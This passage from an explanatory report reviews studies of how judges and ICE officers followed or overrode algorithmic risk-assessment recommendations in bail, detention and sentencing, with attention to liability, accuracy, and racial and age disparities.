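Out of 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky, about 31 would have avoided money bail without the reform, and about 46 did with it. Judges still rejected the advice more than half the time. If the reform pushed nobody toward money bail, judges changed their decision in about 15 of the 69 cases where they would otherwise have required it, which is a reliance of about 22% under the definition by Guo and colleagues. Some of those 15 changes may have happened because judges were now hearing risk levels that they hadn't heard before.

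Albright applies the finding to a common defense of assistive systems. When researchers reported in 2019 that a health care algorithm was racially biased, its developer replied that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" that doctors used. Kentucky judges also had other information, including the charges and a description of the incident, and the recommendation still changed their decisions. A recommendation therefore can't be assumed harmless just because the decision-maker has other information, although the Kentucky result does not prove that doctors respond in the same way.

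Kentucky's procedure may have made the advice unusually influential. A judge on a short phone call, with no defendant present and no lawyers arguing, has fewer facts and arguments to weigh against a recommendation than a judge in a full hearing.

### Smaller effects on release

Some defendants can pay money bail, so requiring it less often need not reduce the number of people in jail by the same amount. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the same reform in 2018 and found a much smaller effect on release. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) summarize the results in a policy brief. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level.

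The effect on bail decisions lasted longer but also faded. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, close to Albright's estimate. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

That may be right, but Kentucky also replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013. Part of the decline could therefore be due to the new tool, which may have placed different people in each category. Albright's data end just before the switch, so her estimates cover roughly the first two years of the policy.

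Averages also hide how heavily a defendant's chance of benefiting from the recommendation depended on the judge. According to the brief by Stevenson and Doleac, some Kentucky judges waived money bail for more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge waived it for 37%, overruling the recommendation nearly two-thirds of the time.

### Better predictions or less blame

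Albright tests two theories of why recommendations change decisions. In the first, a recommendation matters only because it improves the judge's prediction. In the second, it reduces the judge's *liability*, meaning the damage to the judge's reputation when a decision turns out badly. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature had recommended release.

In her model, the judge compares two expected costs:

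cost of money bail = Pr(detention) × cost to the judge of detaining someone

cost of no money bail = Pr(misconduct) × cost to the judge of being blamed for it

In this model, misconduct after a judge demands money bail has no downside for the judge, because the public will think the judge was right to be strict. The judge waives money bail when waiving it has a smaller downside than demanding it.

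Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge counts detaining someone as a loss of 2 units and being blamed for misconduct as a loss of 5. Money bail then has an expected loss of 1, so the judge waives it only when the chance of misconduct is below 20%. If the recommendation reduces the loss from blame to 3, that threshold rises to 33%. A defendant with a 25% chance of misconduct would have faced money bail before the reform but not after it, even though nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

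Under the prediction theory, Kentucky judges' decisions should stay the same, because judges who already know the risk level learn nothing from a recommendation based on it. Under the other theory, lenient decisions should become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones. Albright's data fit this second pattern. The prediction theory has the most trouble explaining the results for obviously low-risk defendants, because judges had so little left to learn about them.

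### Other explanations for the Kentucky pattern

The results are stronger evidence against the prediction theory than for the liability theory, because Albright did not measure blame. In another version of her abstract, she describes the results more broadly, as consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", and liability is only one such cost.

Another possible explanation is that some judges changed their decisions because they thought the law required it, without any concern for their reputations. Under the statute, which Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options* reproduces, a court "shall order" the release of a defendant who poses a low risk, either on a promise to return or on a bond that requires no money up front. A later text on FindLaw has a similar rule for moderate risk, though the court must also consider measures such as GPS monitoring. Judges decide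 the level of risk themselves, which leaves them room to refuse. But if some did feel bound by the law, the Kentucky estimate may be too high for places where the law doesn't back the advice in this way.

Convenience could also have played a part, because judges had to give a reason for refusing the recommendation but not for accepting it. The reason took only a few words, but judges who make many quick decisions may still drift toward the option that needs no explanation.

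A modified prediction theory might also be consistent with the evidence. In Albright's model, judges learn from risk levels only how defendants compare with one another, so "moderate" does not correspond to any particular chance of misconduct. Judges could infer from a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants that the chance is lower than they had assumed. This would be new information even for a judge who had always been given the risk levels. The explanation is less plausible for misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors, whom judges presumably never thought dangerous.

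Another rule that took effect on the same day requires release without money bail for drug offenses that may lead to presumptive probation, unless the court finds that the defendant is a flight risk or a danger (Justia, 2011). Judges who refuse must give their reasons in a written order. Albright does not report removing these cases, so the rule could account for some of the overall rise. It is less likely to explain the gap between defendants with 13 and 14 points, since drug defendants presumably fall on both sides of that cutoff. It could explain the gap only if judges treated the "high" label as grounds for using the exception.

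The liability theory also does not easily explain why the effect faded, since a statute should offer a judge roughly the same protection in 2016 as in 2011. Judges may have discovered that it protected them less than they had hoped, or much of the early response may have come from the attention any new law gets. A better test would hold the advice constant and vary how much blame judges can expect.

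### Judges facing reelection

Elections come close to that test. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares bail judges up for reelection in competitive partisan races with judges who were not. Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly after the election.

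The data cover 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019, with 55 judges, 17 of whom faced reelection in 2017. The tool recommended detention in 20% of cases. Judges released 67% of the defendants it recommended detaining and 88% of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode 23% of its recommendations. More than half of those overrides were releases against advice to detain, the kind of decision that could look worst in an election campaign.

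This fits the liability theory well. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice has nobody to share the blame with, and in an election season more people are paying attention. Albright cites a case in Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for removal after his office had sought low bail for a man who later killed people. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

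But the judges might have become stricter with the same defendants even without the tool. Stevenson and Doleac cite earlier research showing that judges sentence more harshly as reelection approaches, and a worried judge would naturally detain high-risk defendants. To rule this out, the study would have to compare these defendants with equally risky ones for whom judges received no recommendation. The study therefore shows that adherence rises under public pressure, but not how much of the rise is deference to the algorithm.

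### Immigration detention after the release option disappeared

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a change in the opposite direction from Kentucky's. ICE officers decide whether to detain people during their immigration cases, using a risk tool that they can override. Until June 5, 2017, the tool could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

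In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions made shortly before and after that date. The share of people who obtained release, including release on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention for many more people, and although officers had the same power to release people as before, they overrode those recommendations only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release, so the second layer of human review made departures from the tool rarer.

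Unlike Albright's study, Hausman's cannot isolate the effect of the recommendation. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not measure how much each change contributed. Before the change, ICE officers overrode release advice well over half the time but almost never overrode advice to detain. Officers also answer to the managers who changed the software, while judges are independent. An officer who reads the missing release option as an instruction from those managers may simply be obeying a policy.

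An earlier analysis shows why the timing of such a comparison matters. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a sworn statement for a lawsuit against ICE, examines 20,433 decisions by the agency's New York office. Among people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk, officers released about 40% up to June 5, 2017, and 3% afterwards. The yearly totals in the statement allow a finer breakdown of this group.

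| Period | People rated low on both risks | Tool recommended release | Officers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 47 (42%) |
| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 31 (20%) |
| June 6 to December 31, 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |

About half of the fall happened while the tool was still recommending release for nearly everyone in the group. A new administration had taken office in January 2017, and officers were evidently becoming stricter for other reasons. The software change may well have caused much of the remaining fall, but a comparison of averages over several years counts the entire fall as its effect. The 2025 article is more reliable on this point because it focuses on the days around the change.

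### Whether the changed decisions were better

The Kentucky study is good evidence that a recommendation can change judges' decisions, and the ICE study points the same way despite its confound. Neither study shows whether the people making the decisions caught the tool's mistakes. Albright measured bail decisions but not misconduct, so her results don't show whether the additional people who avoided money bail came to court.

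Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail, while ICE wanted to detain more. Both partly succeeded by changing the advice, even though decision-makers could still reject it. People who approve of one reform may well object to the other, and the size of the effect doesn't show which was an improvement.

In the election study, judges detained more high-risk defendants just before the election, but Angelova and colleagues found little change in pretrial misconduct. Their measure counts all defendants, including those in jail, so detaining people who would otherwise have committed misconduct should have lowered it. This suggests that following the recommendations more often increased detention but added little safety, although a small benefit would be easy to miss with only 17 judges on the ballot.

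More direct evidence on errors comes from sentencing guidelines, which recommend a punishment based on a worksheet. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whose study Albright summarizes, looked at cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommendation. Although the judges had full authority to depart from the recommendations, at least some of the mistakenly high or low ones changed the sentences, even after the researchers accounted for other features of the case.

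## Virginia sentencing records: when judges followed the score and when they did not

For some crimes, Virginia's judges receive a risk score along with the state's sentencing guidelines. The state keeps records of every felony sentence since 1995, so researchers can check which defendants got more leniency than the score suggested, which got less, and whether reoffending changed.

### Two tools with opposite aims

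In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission built a risk score to select them and introduced it statewide on July 1, 2002.

The score applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for the offense, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. If the total is below a cut-off, the cover sheet that goes to the judge is marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This alternative, called *diversion*, is probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison (more than 12 months), and probation or another sentence without confinement for someone facing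 jail.

The other tool, introduced in 2001, covers people convicted of rape or sexual assault, and its advice can only make sentences harsher. Depending on the score, it raises the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%.

Both tools widen the range of sentences that comply with the guidelines. Judges make the final decision and must give written reasons only if they sentence outside that range. Unlike judges in Kentucky, they could therefore ignore lenient advice without explaining why. They would normally have to give a written reason for diverting someone with a high score.

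Judges also share this discretion with prosecutors. Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas. The prosecution and defense can see the score while they negotiate, and they often agree on a specific sentence that the judge then approves. Some of the choices recorded as the judge's are therefore the prosecutor's.

### Sentences on either side of the cut-off

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below and just above the cut-offs. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In the *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the later journal version, the difference in sentence length is 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months, but the true difference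 could plausibly be anywhere from a few days to more than three months.

In Virginia, defendants on either side of the cut-off had similar ages, records and recommended sentences. That makes the comparison cleaner than the one in Kentucky, where the share of defendants with felony convictions jumped at the cut-off. The tool for sex offenders also influenced judges. People just above its first cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after sentencing than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer.

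Judges diverted only 44% of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion. Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy*, citing Stevenson and Doleac, reports that judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert and 27% of recommendations against it. The working paper puts the second rate at 16%, perhaps because the versions define diversion differently.

Judges varied widely around the averages. In their policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac report that the strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, also found that judges differed greatly in how much they used the tool and disagreed about whether they should use it at all.

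### No fall in incarceration or reoffending

The cut-off results show that the advice changed some sentences, but they don't show whether the policy met its goals. To test that, Stevenson and Doleac used a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing defendants who were eligible for the nonviolent tool with those who were not, before and after July 2002. The table gives estimates from the journal version's appendix, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from its standard errors.

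| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 0% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | +1.6 points | +0.4 to +2.7 |
| New felony charge within three years of sentencing | +0.6 points | −1.0 to +2.2 |

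None of these outcomes improved. Reconvictions after release rose by more than chance would easily explain, but new charges did not clearly rise. This is weak evidence that the tool increased crime and stronger evidence against a large benefit. Earlier simulations of bail decisions had suggested that following an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people.

Judges also reacted when the box was unchecked, so incarceration did not fall. After the tool was introduced, sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. The legislature had wanted a tool that only reduced sentences, but judges seem to have read the lack of a recommendation as advice against leniency.

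Moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people should reduce crime if the score can tell them apart. Virginia's score could do this only to a limited degree. When one person who reoffended was compared with one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with much more information about each defendant, and it reached only 59.1%. Even if judges had followed the score in every case, their ability to prevent crime would therefore have been limited.

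The sex offender tool's effects were even further from its design. In the working paper, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated after the tool's adoption, and their sentences fell by about 24%. In *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found that sentences fell for rape but rose for sexual assault. Several judges told the researchers that a low score protects them if they are lenient and the person reoffends, which matches Albright's liability theory. That could explain the fall in rape sentences, though nobody measured how much blame the judges expected.

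Judges also responded less to the nonviolent tool over time. The gap in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The effects of early training and novelty may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and decided that they learned little from it.

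### Leniency toward young defendants

Being under 30 adds 13 points to Virginia's nonviolent risk score, more than the 9 points for having been incarcerated five or more times. Young defendants therefore qualify for diversion less often. Among defendants with the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, those aged 23 or older were 15 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than those under 23.

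Judges partly reversed the score's penalty for youth. In the working paper, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence. The difference was about as large among defendants with high scores, although judges diverted only 16% of that group overall. In the journal version's appendix, young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than those of comparable older defendants.

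After the tool was adopted, young defendants' chance of incarceration still rose by about 4 percentage points more than that of older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12% more. Judges had already been lenient toward the young before 2002, and the score seems to have reduced that leniency without ending it.

### Unequal leniency by race

The score does not include race, but it includes several factors that differ between Black and white defendants, such as past incarceration, employment and marital status. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence.

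Judges' departures from the score added to this gap. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones with the same score and recommended sentence. The working paper found no clear difference among low-risk defendants. An abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) in the AI Incident Database instead reports that judges followed lenient advice more often for white defendants. Both versions show more leniency for white defendants, but they differ on where in the range of scores it occurred.

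According to estimates in the journal version's appendix, Black defendants' sentences were about 27% longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score. Accounting for the recommended sentence reduced the difference to 15%, and accounting for which judge heard the case reduced it to 12%. The difference stayed at about 12% when the researchers added their own prediction of reoffending, which used race as an input. Judges' leniency toward white defendants therefore doesn't seem to reflect a lower measured risk. The records may still lack facts that mattered to the judge, such as what the two sides had negotiated.

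Selective adherence would produce a racial gap among people with equal scores, but such a gap doesn't prove that judges treated the *advice* differently by race. Virginia's judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the tool existed, and Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities after its adoption, though they could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' relative sentence length. Most of the gap may therefore be a disparity that existed before the tool and that the tool did not correct.

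Stevenson and Doleac's working paper reports that, among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the score, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants' after Virginia adopted it. They call this a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, because their method for identifying responsive judges is noisy and those judges may differ from the others in other respects.

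### Unequal overrides in Kentucky

Kentucky provides more direct evidence that advice can widen a racial gap. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied the state's 2011 reform. According to Low (2019), her early results showed that judges were more likely to overrule the advice against money bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black. In the later version of the paper, Albright concludes that the lenient recommendations increased the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

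One explanation is that judges interpreted the same label differently depending on the defendant's race, which would be selective adherence. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* quotes the view that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants but treated it as a warning for Black defendants.

The gap could also appear if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Low describes evidence from Stevenson that judges in Kentucky's rural counties, where most defendants were white, became much more lenient after the reform, while judges in more mixed urban counties changed less. Suppose a rural judge hears 90 white and 10 Black defendants, an urban judge hears 50 of each, and before a reform both waive money bail for 30% of each group. If the rural judge then waives it for 60% of each group and the urban judge changes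 nothing, 49% of all white defendants avoid money bail, compared with 35% of Black defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac write that regional differences account for most of the increase in Kentucky's racial gap, and the later version of Albright's paper also points to differences between decision-makers. If they are right, training individual judges to recognize their biases would leave most of the gap in place, and getting urban judges to follow the recommendation more often would do more to close it. Either way, Black defendants benefited less from the lenient policy than white defendants with the same scores because judges were free not to follow it.

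### What full compliance would have done

To find out what judges' discretion changed in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac simulated sentences under strict adherence to the nonviolent tool. They had to decide what adherence means, because the box recommends an alternative punishment without naming one. Three of the versions in the journal article's appendix differ as follows:

- **Full diversion:** everyone recommended for diversion avoids jail and prison, and everyone else keeps their actual sentence.
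- **Partial diversion:** the same, except that people facing prison get 12 months in jail.
- **Uniform sentences:** everyone recommended for diversion avoids jail and prison, and everyone else gets the average sentence for their score and recommended sentence.

The table shows how the chance of incarceration changed after the tool's adoption, in percentage points.

| | Actual | Full diversion | Partial diversion | Uniform sentences |
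|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible defendants | +1.0 | −19.3 | −7.3 | −7.3 |
| Under 23, relative to older | About +4 | +12.1 | +7.6 | +15.8 |
| Black, relative to other defendants | No clear change | +3.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |

The working paper's main simulation resembles the version with uniform sentences and gives a similar figure for young defendants, 15 points. That figure may be too high because an average sentence is rarely zero, so this version may count nearly everyone with a high score as incarcerated, including people whom judges gave probation. But in every version, the age gap would have grown by more than the actual 4 points. The results for race are much less certain, and all three estimates are compatible with no change.

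Under full diversion, the age gap widens because older defendants qualify more often and so gain more, but nobody serves longer than they actually did. Young defendants with high scores would be worse off only if judges also had to stop making exceptions for them, as in the version with uniform sentences.

The simulations also show that judges used their discretion to incarcerate many people whom the tool had recommended for diversion, as well as to spare some young people with high scores. In the journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe strict adherence as a trade-off, with less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. A rule that required judges to accept lenient advice but let them reject harsh advice might avoid much of that trade-off. It would still let judges be unequally lenient toward people with high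 scores, the group in which the working paper found the racial gap.

### Bias or legitimate judgment

A judge who gives probation to a high-risk 20-year-old has made a mistake by the tool's standard, but the decision may be correct under criminal law. Judges consider how much a person deserves to be punished as well as what they might do next, and the law has long treated young people as less to blame because they are more impulsive and more easily influenced. Every state has a separate justice system for people below a certain age, and several have special provisions for young adults. Stevenson and Slobogin argue in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that risk scores obscure the conflict that arises when youth raises a person's risk but lowers their blame.

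Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes a judge who is deciding what to do about a young woman and learns that she is "high risk". If the judge doesn't know that her score is high largely because of her age, the label may make her seem more blameworthy, even though her youth is a reason for leniency. A judge who discounts the score for this reason is taking blameworthiness into account, which the tool was never designed to measure. Virginia's judges could look up the points in the worksheets, but the cover sheet shows only whether the box is checked.

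Other departures from the score in Virginia also look like mercy. Judges were more lenient toward women and unemployed people than toward others with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have worried about separating mothers from their children, or felt sympathy for people who broke the law because they were poor. These motives are guesses, since the data don't include the judges' reasons.

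The racial gap has no similar defense. The law does not treat being white as a reason for leniency, so the gap is justified only if it reflects some legitimate difference that the records miss. Whether leniency counts as judgment or bias depends on whether the law accepts the reason for it. We can't separate the two from the statistics alone, because in both cases a group receives shorter sentences than its scores would predict.

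The same discretion can produce both patterns because a judge who can depart from a score for a good reason can also do so for a bad one. Suppose a judge sentences two 20-year-olds, one white and one Black, with identical high scores. The judge gives the white defendant probation because of his youth and sends the Black defendant to jail because of his score. Each decision would look reasonable by itself, and the unequal treatment would show only when someone compared many such cases. Requiring written reasons might not expose it, since both reasons would be acceptable.

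Discretion can also narrow racial gaps relative to an algorithm's advice. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied a different tool and found that the decisions people made with it had much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm would have produced alone. But disparities were no smaller than before the tool was adopted. The people using it may have kept their old standards and ignored advice that would have increased disparities. That would be a benefit of human review, but only compared with full automation.

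Mercy and bias would not make judges better at catching the tool's prediction errors. Stevenson and Doleac compared the score with their own model's predictions and found no sign that judges departed from the score more often when the two disagreed. Their model used much of the same information as the tool, so this test could not detect judges acting on something they had learned in the courtroom. The null result for reoffending also gives no sign that such knowledge helped judges correct the tool.

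This conflict of aims also matters for studies that compare judges with algorithms. If a judge releases a young defendant whom an algorithm rates as dangerous, a study that looks only at later crimes will count the release as a prediction error, even if the judge knew the risk and accepted it. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be similarly reluctant to jail young people when deciding bail, and they argue that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges misjudge risk.

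## Judges' overrides compared with the algorithm's own choices

Bail is a better test than sentencing of whether overrides fix errors or add them, because the law often gives bail judges a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), by Angelova and colleagues, covers a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges may consider only facts about a defendant that bear on the risk of pretrial misconduct. They may not, for example, jail people for refusing to admit guilt.

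### Bail decisions in one city

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool adds up points for things like age, criminal record and probation status to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for people who score 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

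The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and some facts the tool doesn't use, such as a description of the alleged crime, whether the person is homeless and any concerns a pretrial officer has noted. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing starts. The hearing takes place by video, almost always without a prosecutor, and usually lasts less than five minutes.

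The judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all its recommendations. The tool still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

### Why the release rate must stay fixed

Judges may override a tool because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers did, or because they disagree about which people are risky. Only the second kind of disagreement shows whether judges can spot the tool's errors. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with a hypothetical rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest scores:

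effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates are shares of the people released. A positive number means that the judge's choices were less accurate than the algorithm's.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar defendants. For each judge, the algorithm rates 700 defendants low risk, 200 medium and 100 high. If released, 10% of the low-risk group, 20% of the medium-risk group and 40% of the high-risk group would commit misconduct. The algorithm recommends releasing the low and medium groups. If a judge followed that advice, 110 of the 900 people released, or 12.2%, would commit misconduct.

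| | Released | Misconduct under the judge | Misconduct under the algorithm at the same release rate | Effect of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 80 (11.4%) | 70 (10.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 105 (11.7%) | 110 (12.2%) | −0.6 points |

A judge can lower the misconduct rate just by releasing fewer people. The strict judge has the lowest rate, below even the algorithm's at its own cut-off, but if the algorithm had also released only 700 people, its rate would have been lower still, at 10%. The strict judge must therefore have jailed some fairly safe people and released riskier ones. The lenient judge has a higher rate than the strict judge but chose whom to jail better than the algorithm did. Of the 100 people this judge jailed, 45 would have committed misconduct, compared with 40 of the 100 whom the algorithm would have jailed.

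Random release is another benchmark. In this example, it would lead to a misconduct rate of 15%, the average for all 1,000 defendants, no matter how many the court released.

### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

In a real court, nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and colleagues get around this selection problem by using the city's duty roster. Cases largely go to whichever judge is working when the defendant is arrested, so judges on similar shifts see similar defendants, as the defendants' recorded characteristics confirm.

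Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Few outcomes are missing for these judges, so their misconduct rate is close to the true rate for everyone below that score. Where no judge releases everyone below a score, the researchers plot the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extend the line to a 100% release rate. If judges who release 80% of a group see 12% misconduct and those who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release. Repeating this for many cut-offs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

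Without this method, the researchers could assume only that somewhere between none and all of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than a lottery would have. In the abstract of the published version, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures and describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

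For most judges in this city, human review did not reduce harm. They could have matched the algorithm's accuracy by following its ranking of defendants, but their overrides made the results worse. The study does not show whether the city would have been better off without the tool, because the judges had it throughout.

A rough calculation from the standard errors puts the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between about 78% and nearly 100%. The range for the share who did worse than a lottery is about 42% to 97%, so it is less clear that most judges did. The results also depend on extending the lines correctly. In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

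Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the paper's estimated rate if judges had released everyone is only 14.7%. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, with about 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of about 13 among the 83 whom judges released. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, a lower rate than among those whom judges did release. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that jailing many of these defendants had little benefit.

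The results fit earlier simulations. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learning model and estimated that following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate. The judges never saw the model's advice, so the simulation does not test their overrides. Angelova and colleagues built a similar model for the mid-Atlantic city. It lowered misconduct by 0.4 percentage points more than the city's simple points system did, and it outperformed 95% of judges.

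### What set the better judges apart

Judges' performance was fairly stable over time. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's earlier cases predicted performance 1 point worse than the algorithm's, the judge's performance in the later cases was about 0.7 points worse. This would be unlikely if the differences were just luck.

To find out what the better judges had in common, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. The better group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This threshold is lenient, so the group probably contains some judges who did worse than the algorithm. As a group, they still had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's rates were 3.5 points above it.

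The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, so counting overrides would not have identified them. Experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor didn't predict performance either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this could be chance, because eight traits were tested on only 62 judges. In a study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments, described in Inquest by one of its researchers, judges who had been police officers or prosecutors were about 4% more likely to order detention. This suggests they were stricter, but a strict judge can still be accurate.

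The better and weaker judges treated the facts that the algorithm uses in much the same way. For each group, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed about equally well, and both were slightly less accurate than the city's tool. The better judges outperformed the model trained on their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

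The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither of these predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges lowered their release rate by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually made the earlier release decision. A graph in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*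 (2024), shows the weaker judges' rate down by about 12 points at its lowest. Across all judges, most of the extra detentions were of people the tool had recommended releasing, and nonwhite defendants' release rate fell by 10 points while white defendants' rate hardly changed. The misconduct rate did not clearly improve.

The groups also set different conditions. Among defendants with the same risk score, the better judges required money bail about 10 percentage points less often, but ordered supervision about 13 points more often and drug or alcohol conditions about 9 points more often. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of these judges' advantage came from reducing risk rather than predicting it better, and the measure cannot separate the two.

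In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance use and defendants' finances, and less to race. This matches the court records, but a survey this small can't establish much by itself.

In this city, the more accurate judges also tended to do well on racial fairness. Angelova and colleagues estimated the gap in release rates between white and nonwhite defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of all judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm would have produced, though the gaps did not disappear. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to be in this third.

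### When judges follow release advice more often

A study from the research organization RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), found that 15% of judges followed the tool's release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often rejected these recommendations tended to penalize people more heavily than the tool did for their criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

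Judges who followed the algorithm's advice more often released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed it less often, but reoffending did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the advice more often. If the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, the stricter judges jailed many people by overriding the algorithm, without making the public measurably safer.

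Angelova and colleagues found something similar in the city they studied, where misconduct rates did not rise with judges' release rates. But judges who follow the tool may also be more lenient in general, so persuading a strict judge to follow it might not have the same effect. The comparison also covers only one kind of override, detaining people whom the tool would release, so it doesn't test whether judges are right to release people whom the tool would detain.

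### Parole officers who chose stricter supervision

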